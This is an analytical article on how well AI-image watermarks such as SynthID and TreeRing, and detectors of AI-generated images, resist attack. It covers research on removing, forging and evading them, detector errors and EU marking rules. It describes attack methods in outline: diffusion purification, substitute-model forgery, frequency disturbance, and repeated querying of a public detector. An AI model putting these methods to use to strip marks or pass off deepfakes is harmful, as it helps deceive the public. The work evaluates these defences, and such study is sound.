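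The experiment shows that forgery can work without the key. Saberi and colleagues report no quality scores for the forged images, so it is unclear how convincing they look. Blending in noise can leave visible grain.

The substitute model is less reliable for forgery than for removal. *WAVES* used one to try to add TreeRing's watermark to clean images and failed even at the largest pixel change it allowed. Forgery is harder because the attacker must reproduce the hidden pattern closely rather than just disturb it. This difficulty also helps explain the AUROC of 0.14, because small shifts in the scores of unwatermarked images can reverse the ranking without moving any of those images over a realistic detection threshold.

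### Classifiers that need no watermark

The fourth experiment tested Theorem 2's trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and its tolerance of noise. Saberi and colleagues took frames from FaceForensics++, a public collection of manipulated videos. The frames were made with two face-swapping programs, one based on conventional computer graphics and the other on machine learning. Each training set had about 4,300 real faces and 3,500 manipulated ones, and no person appeared in both the training and test images.

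The researchers fixed the early layers of a standard image network, which turn a picture into features, and trained the remaining layers to classify those features. During training they added random noise to the features, using a different amount for each detector. They measured how much noise each detector could tolerate before its classification changed 1% of the time. Detectors that tolerated more noise had lower AUROCs. This held for both face-swapping programs and for a second network.

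Theorem 2 predicts this direction, but the experiment does not test the theorem strictly. The researchers did not measure the Wasserstein distance that sets the theorem's limit, so the detectors' AUROCs may have been far below that limit. Training on noisy features also makes the task harder, and accuracy could have fallen for that reason alone. A stricter test would estimate the distance, calculate the limit and check how close the best detectors come to it.

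The noise in this experiment was also random, whereas an attacker would choose the changes. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested four classifiers against deliberate changes of up to 8/255 on 1,500 images. The strongest attack used the other three classifiers to alter each image, without access to the one being tested. It cut the average AUROC from 0.875 to almost zero. The figure fell below 0.5 because the attack altered both real and generated images, as in the TreeRing experiment.

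Shrinking and compressing the attacked images, as a social media platform might, raised the average AUROC only to 0.015. Much heavier degradation raised it to 0.28 but also cut the AUROC on unattacked images to 0.67.

HIVE, a commercial detector, did better, but the attack still lowered its AUROC on 200 images from 0.989 to 0.766. The drop looks more serious at a false-positive rate of 5%, where HIVE caught 99% of the generated images before the attack and 30% afterwards. HIVE's developers confirmed the results.

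Mavali and colleagues also tried a simple defence. Two of the four classifiers get their features from CLIP, a widely used image model. In one of them, they replaced CLIP with a milder and then a stronger variant of a version that other researchers had trained to resist deliberate changes. Under the strongest attack, the original classifier's AUROC was close to zero. The two defended versions scored 0.69 and 0.76 according to the paper's text, but 0.61 and 0.72 according to its table. Either pair is a large improvement, although the researchers did not design a new attack against the defence.

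The defence reduced AUROC on unattacked images from 0.914 to 0.883 with the milder variant and 0.844 with the stronger one. This resembles the trade-off in Theorem 2, but again nobody measured the distance needed to determine whether the theorem requires such a loss. At the classifiers' fixed threshold, however, the milder variant was slightly more accurate on unattacked images than the original, at 82.7% compared with 80.9%.

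## Watermarks in use and the promises built on them

### The 2023 promises and the argument over the paper

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies committed at the White House to developing ways for users to tell when content is AI-generated. In the wording Tech Brew quoted, "a watermarking system" was only an example, so companies could use other methods. In late August, Google DeepMind released a beta version of SynthID, an invisible image watermark, and warned that it "isn't foolproof".

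The Maryland preprint followed about a month later. Saberi and colleagues did not test SynthID or measure how much it changes an image, so neither their experiments nor Theorem 1 gives a figure for SynthID.

In interviews, Feizi went well beyond the conclusions of the paper, which describes designing a robust watermark as "a challenging but not necessarily impossible task". "We broke all of them," he told WIRED, in the article that TRAILS reposted, and he said of low-perturbation watermarks, "There's no hope." He told Tech Brew that unreliable watermarking provides "zero information". In an excerpt from The Verge on the University of Maryland website, he calls the problem "theoretically impossible to be solved reliably".

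The evidence fits the paper's wording better than "there's no hope" or "zero information." Saying "there's no hope" would require a theorem that guarantees large errors, but Theorem 1 guarantees almost none at the distances in the paper's table. A detector gives "zero information" only if it flags unmarked images as often as marked ones, so attackers would have to forge the mark on real photographs about as often as it survives on generated pictures. Feizi's point is stronger for a single disputed picture, such as an obscene photograph falsely marked to embarrass an AI company, because a capable forger may well have worked on it.

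The group kept working on watermarks. In 2024, Saberi, Sadasivan, Feizi and two colleagues proposed DREW, a method that relies on watermarking to trace data to its source. Gowal and colleagues cite both DREW and the attack paper.

Other researchers accepted that the attacks worked but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told WIRED that "nobody thinks that watermarking alone will be sufficient" but that robust watermarking is part of the solution. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at Maryland, said, "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things." He regards watermarking as harm reduction, which catches unsophisticated fakes even if experts can evade it. Yuxin Wen, then his doctoral student, said that how much the attacks matter depends on what people had hoped watermarks would do. Goldstein and Wen had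 a stake in the debate because they helped to design TreeRing, one of the watermarks attacked.

Later cases support Goldstein. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, in which Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID mark. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that British fact-checkers found one in a crowd scene shared as a photograph of a London march. Whoever made these pictures had evidently not removed the mark. But both pictures had spread widely or been online for months by the time fact-checkers reported it, so the watermark helped correct the deception but did not prevent it.

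A partial system can also do harm if people trust it too much. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that people may put false confidence in whatever the tools label genuine. Goldstein's harm reduction therefore depends on users knowing that a picture without a mark may still be fake.

### How Google designed SynthID

Gowal and colleagues at Google started from much the same view of security as Goldstein. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. They wanted to stop attackers who can't see inside the system from removing marks at scale, a more modest aim than stopping every determined expert.

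SynthID uses one neural network, the encoder, to add a watermark to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, to detect it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark for every image model it runs, whereas TreeRing works only with diffusion models. Google can also improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot fix weaknesses in the watermarks of pictures that people have already downloaded.

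Several of SynthID's defences correspond to the Maryland attacks. Its engineers trained it to survive weak forms of regeneration, in which a neural network compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They also made each mark depend on the picture that carries it, so that a mark copied from one image should not work on another. This is a sensible defence against forgery by blending, and it is consistent with the Maryland finding that RivaGAN, which also adapts its mark to the picture, was the hardest to forge.

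To further protect against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a compact description of each generated image. A checker would then accept a mark only if the picture also matched a stored description. A real photograph with a forged mark would normally fail that test. But storage costs and accidental matches increase as the collection grows, so an operator might have to delete old entries.

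The published test results cover everyday edits. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 ImageNet photographs and applied 30 kinds of change, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of the watermarked images. With each edit at its harshest setting, it detected 99.72%. For WAM, the best competing watermark, the rates were 90.6% and 83.4%.

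StegaStamp, which resisted purification well in the Maryland experiments, scored only 72% on the first of these tests. Geometric changes such as rotation cut its detection rate to about 25%. It also left the most visible flaws in a study with human raters. A watermark can therefore survive diffusion purification but fail under rotation, and embedding a watermark by changing the image a lot reduces the image's quality.

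In Google's own tests, SynthID survived ordinary edits much better than earlier watermarks did, which is what a platform needs for most pictures. But none of the 30 edits was a deliberate removal attack, so the tests don't show how well SynthID withstands the attacks in the Maryland paper.

### Attempts to remove SynthID

Outside researchers have tried to answer that, with less complete evidence. In *UnMarker*, presented at a 2025 security conference, Kassis and Hengartner argue that because a watermark has to work in any picture and survive edits, it must lie in the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies, meaning how much of the picture consists of gradual changes and how much of sharp ones. Their attack disturbs those strengths and crops the image slightly. It doesn't need the detector or, unlike the Maryland substitute-model attack, a training set of marked and unmarked images.

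Kassis and Hengartner tested seven published watermarks, and the best had a detection rate of 43% after the attack. They call the watermarks "useless" at that level. A detector that catches 43% of marked images while flagging one unmarked image in 1,000 is far better than guessing, though it would miss most of an attacker's pictures. An article from United Nations University says that anything below 50% is no better than chance, but it confuses the detection rate with AUROC and bit accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

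According to the same article, UnMarker cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, reports only that the attack worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID. The release doesn't give a sample size, explain how the team checked for the watermark, or include a response from Google.

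In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3 generator, ran nine removal attacks on them and asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether each result still carried a SynthID mark. Eight attacks succeeded on all 20 pictures. Two of the eight were versions of their own method, which shifts a picture's compressed description while trying to preserve its appearance. Another was the diffusion attack by Zhao and colleagues, which is closely related to the Maryland purification.

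The only attack that failed compresses and rebuilds a picture with a small neural network, and it failed on all 20. This is the weak kind of regeneration that Gowal and colleagues say they trained SynthID to survive. The result suggests that the training protected SynthID against the attack it targeted but not against stronger ones.

Twenty pictures is a small sample. An attack with a true success rate of 86% would still succeed on all 20 about one time in twenty. The result for UnMarker is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If SynthID detected 21% of pictures after that attack, all 20 would escape detection only about one time in a hundred. The two teams may have tested different versions of SynthID or run the attack differently.

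The way Cao and colleagues checked for the mark is a larger concern. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file in a chat for every later one. If the first file was marked and a later one wasn't, or the reverse, the later answer was wrong. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and his own tests were consistent with that.

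Cao and colleagues describe using Gemini's verification procedure but don't mention starting a new chat for each picture. If they checked all 20 results of an attack in one chat before the fix, all 20 would have received the same verdict, and the attack would have scored either 0% or 100%. Every attack in their table has one of those two scores. Very strong and very weak attacks would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove an error, but the experiment needs repeating with each picture checked in a new chat.

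These attacks also damage the image. Cao and colleagues report that a mild setting of their attack was enough for watermarks like SynthID, with a PSNR of 25.4 dB, slightly worse than the 26 dB of the Maryland purification at t = 0.2. On their combined quality score, where higher is better, the older diffusion attack did almost as well as theirs on the SynthID pictures, scoring 3.66 against 3.87.

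Cao and colleagues call their work the first study of how a commercial image watermark stands up to removal attacks. This conflicts with the Waterloo announcement, which lists the commercial watermark SynthID among the systems that UnMarker defeated. The two teams also disagree about whether UnMarker defeats Stable Signature. In tests by Cao and colleagues, 93% of that watermark's hidden bits survived the attack, more than enough for detection, but the Waterloo announcement lists it among UnMarker's successes.

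Google disputes a developer's claim to have figured out how SynthID works, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, a copy of a report by The Verge. The developer also conceded that he had only confused the decoder, not deleted the mark.

Journalists have judged SynthID more favorably than these researchers have. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) states this view in its title, and the French summary *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner* describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression. This agrees with Google's own figures for everyday edits. It is also compatible with the removal results, since a watermark can survive nearly everything people normally do to pictures and still be vulnerable to a diffusion model.

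### Errors without an attacker

The Gemini fault could make a real photograph look artificial without anyone forging a mark. Gemini also gave conflicting results in January 2026, when The Intercept (2026) tested it repeatedly on one image that the White House had posted. Its first answer was that the image carried signs of Google's AI, and its answer in the third test was that it did not. A reader can't tell from such answers whether the watermark, the decoder or the chatbot failed.

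Google released a separate public detector in October 2026. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that it would soon cover Apple's models as well. By then, more than 180 billion pieces of content carried the SynthID watermark, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). A year earlier, Gowal and colleagues had counted over ten billion watermarked images and video frames.

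Within two weeks, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five cases can't establish an error rate. At the 0.1% false-positive rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their tests, 5,000 genuine photographs would produce about five false alarms, and the public may check far more than that. Even at a low average rate, a false alarm can harm the politician whose real photograph is labelled as AI-made.

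Google's public detector makes SynthID more useful to fact-checkers, but it also opens the watermark to black-box attacks, because anyone can now alter a picture and recheck it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Gowal and colleagues list a cap on queries as one defence. Kassis and Hengartner consider watermarks vulnerable whenever the public can query the detector, and they designed UnMarker for the harder case in which nobody can.

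### OpenAI's adoption and the European rules

OpenAI took much longer than Google to put an invisible watermark on its images. Gowal and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI had announced one for its DALL-E 3 generator but had not released it. By July 2026, OpenAI had adopted Google's watermark, SynthID. Schenk reported that content from ChatGPT carried SynthID marks and that OpenAI ran its own website for checking them, because Gemini could recognise only the marks on Google's content. In November 2026, *SynthID*, a guide by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, listed Google, OpenAI and the South Korean company Kakao among the watermark's users.

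A shared watermark makes checking easier if the detectors recognise one another's marks. It also makes a successful attack more valuable, since the same method might work on several companies' pictures. Gowal and colleagues point out that business customers can obtain the same picture with and without the mark, and that such pairs make attacks much easier. Each new partner adds another place where such pairs could leak.

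The European Union's AI Act makes marking a legal duty. Article 50, as quoted in Goedecke's *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), requires AI outputs to be "detectable as artificially generated". The Act's transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). They also require anyone who publishes deepfakes to label them clearly. On 10 June, the Commission published the Code, which sets out practical steps for meeting the obligations and which companies may choose to sign.

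Article 50 requires marking methods to be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. How far this addresses the weaknesses reported in the Maryland paper depends on what "robust" means. Google's figures suggest that SynthID easily meets a standard limited to compression, cropping and colour filters. No published test shows that it meets a stricter standard that includes deliberate removal with a diffusion model, and a small test by Cao and colleagues suggests that it doesn't. A company could cite the Maryland experiments to argue that the stricter standard isn't feasible, though the paper's conclusion leaves open the possibility that a better watermark might meet it.

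Researchers usually propose strengthening a watermark by adding other marks. Gowal and colleagues expect companies to combine watermarks with C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata. Metadata is easy to remove and is often lost by accident, and the watermark can then serve as a backup. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), which cites the Maryland paper, combines two kinds of watermark to resist UnMarker.

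Whether layered watermarks protect better against removal or forgery depends on how many marks a checker requires. If any one mark is enough to label a picture AI-generated, an attacker has to remove them all to escape detection but needs to forge only one. Requiring every mark makes forgery harder, but an attacker can then escape detection by removing a single mark. Regulators and companies using layered watermarks therefore face the same trade-off between evasion error and spoofing error as when they set the threshold of a single detector.
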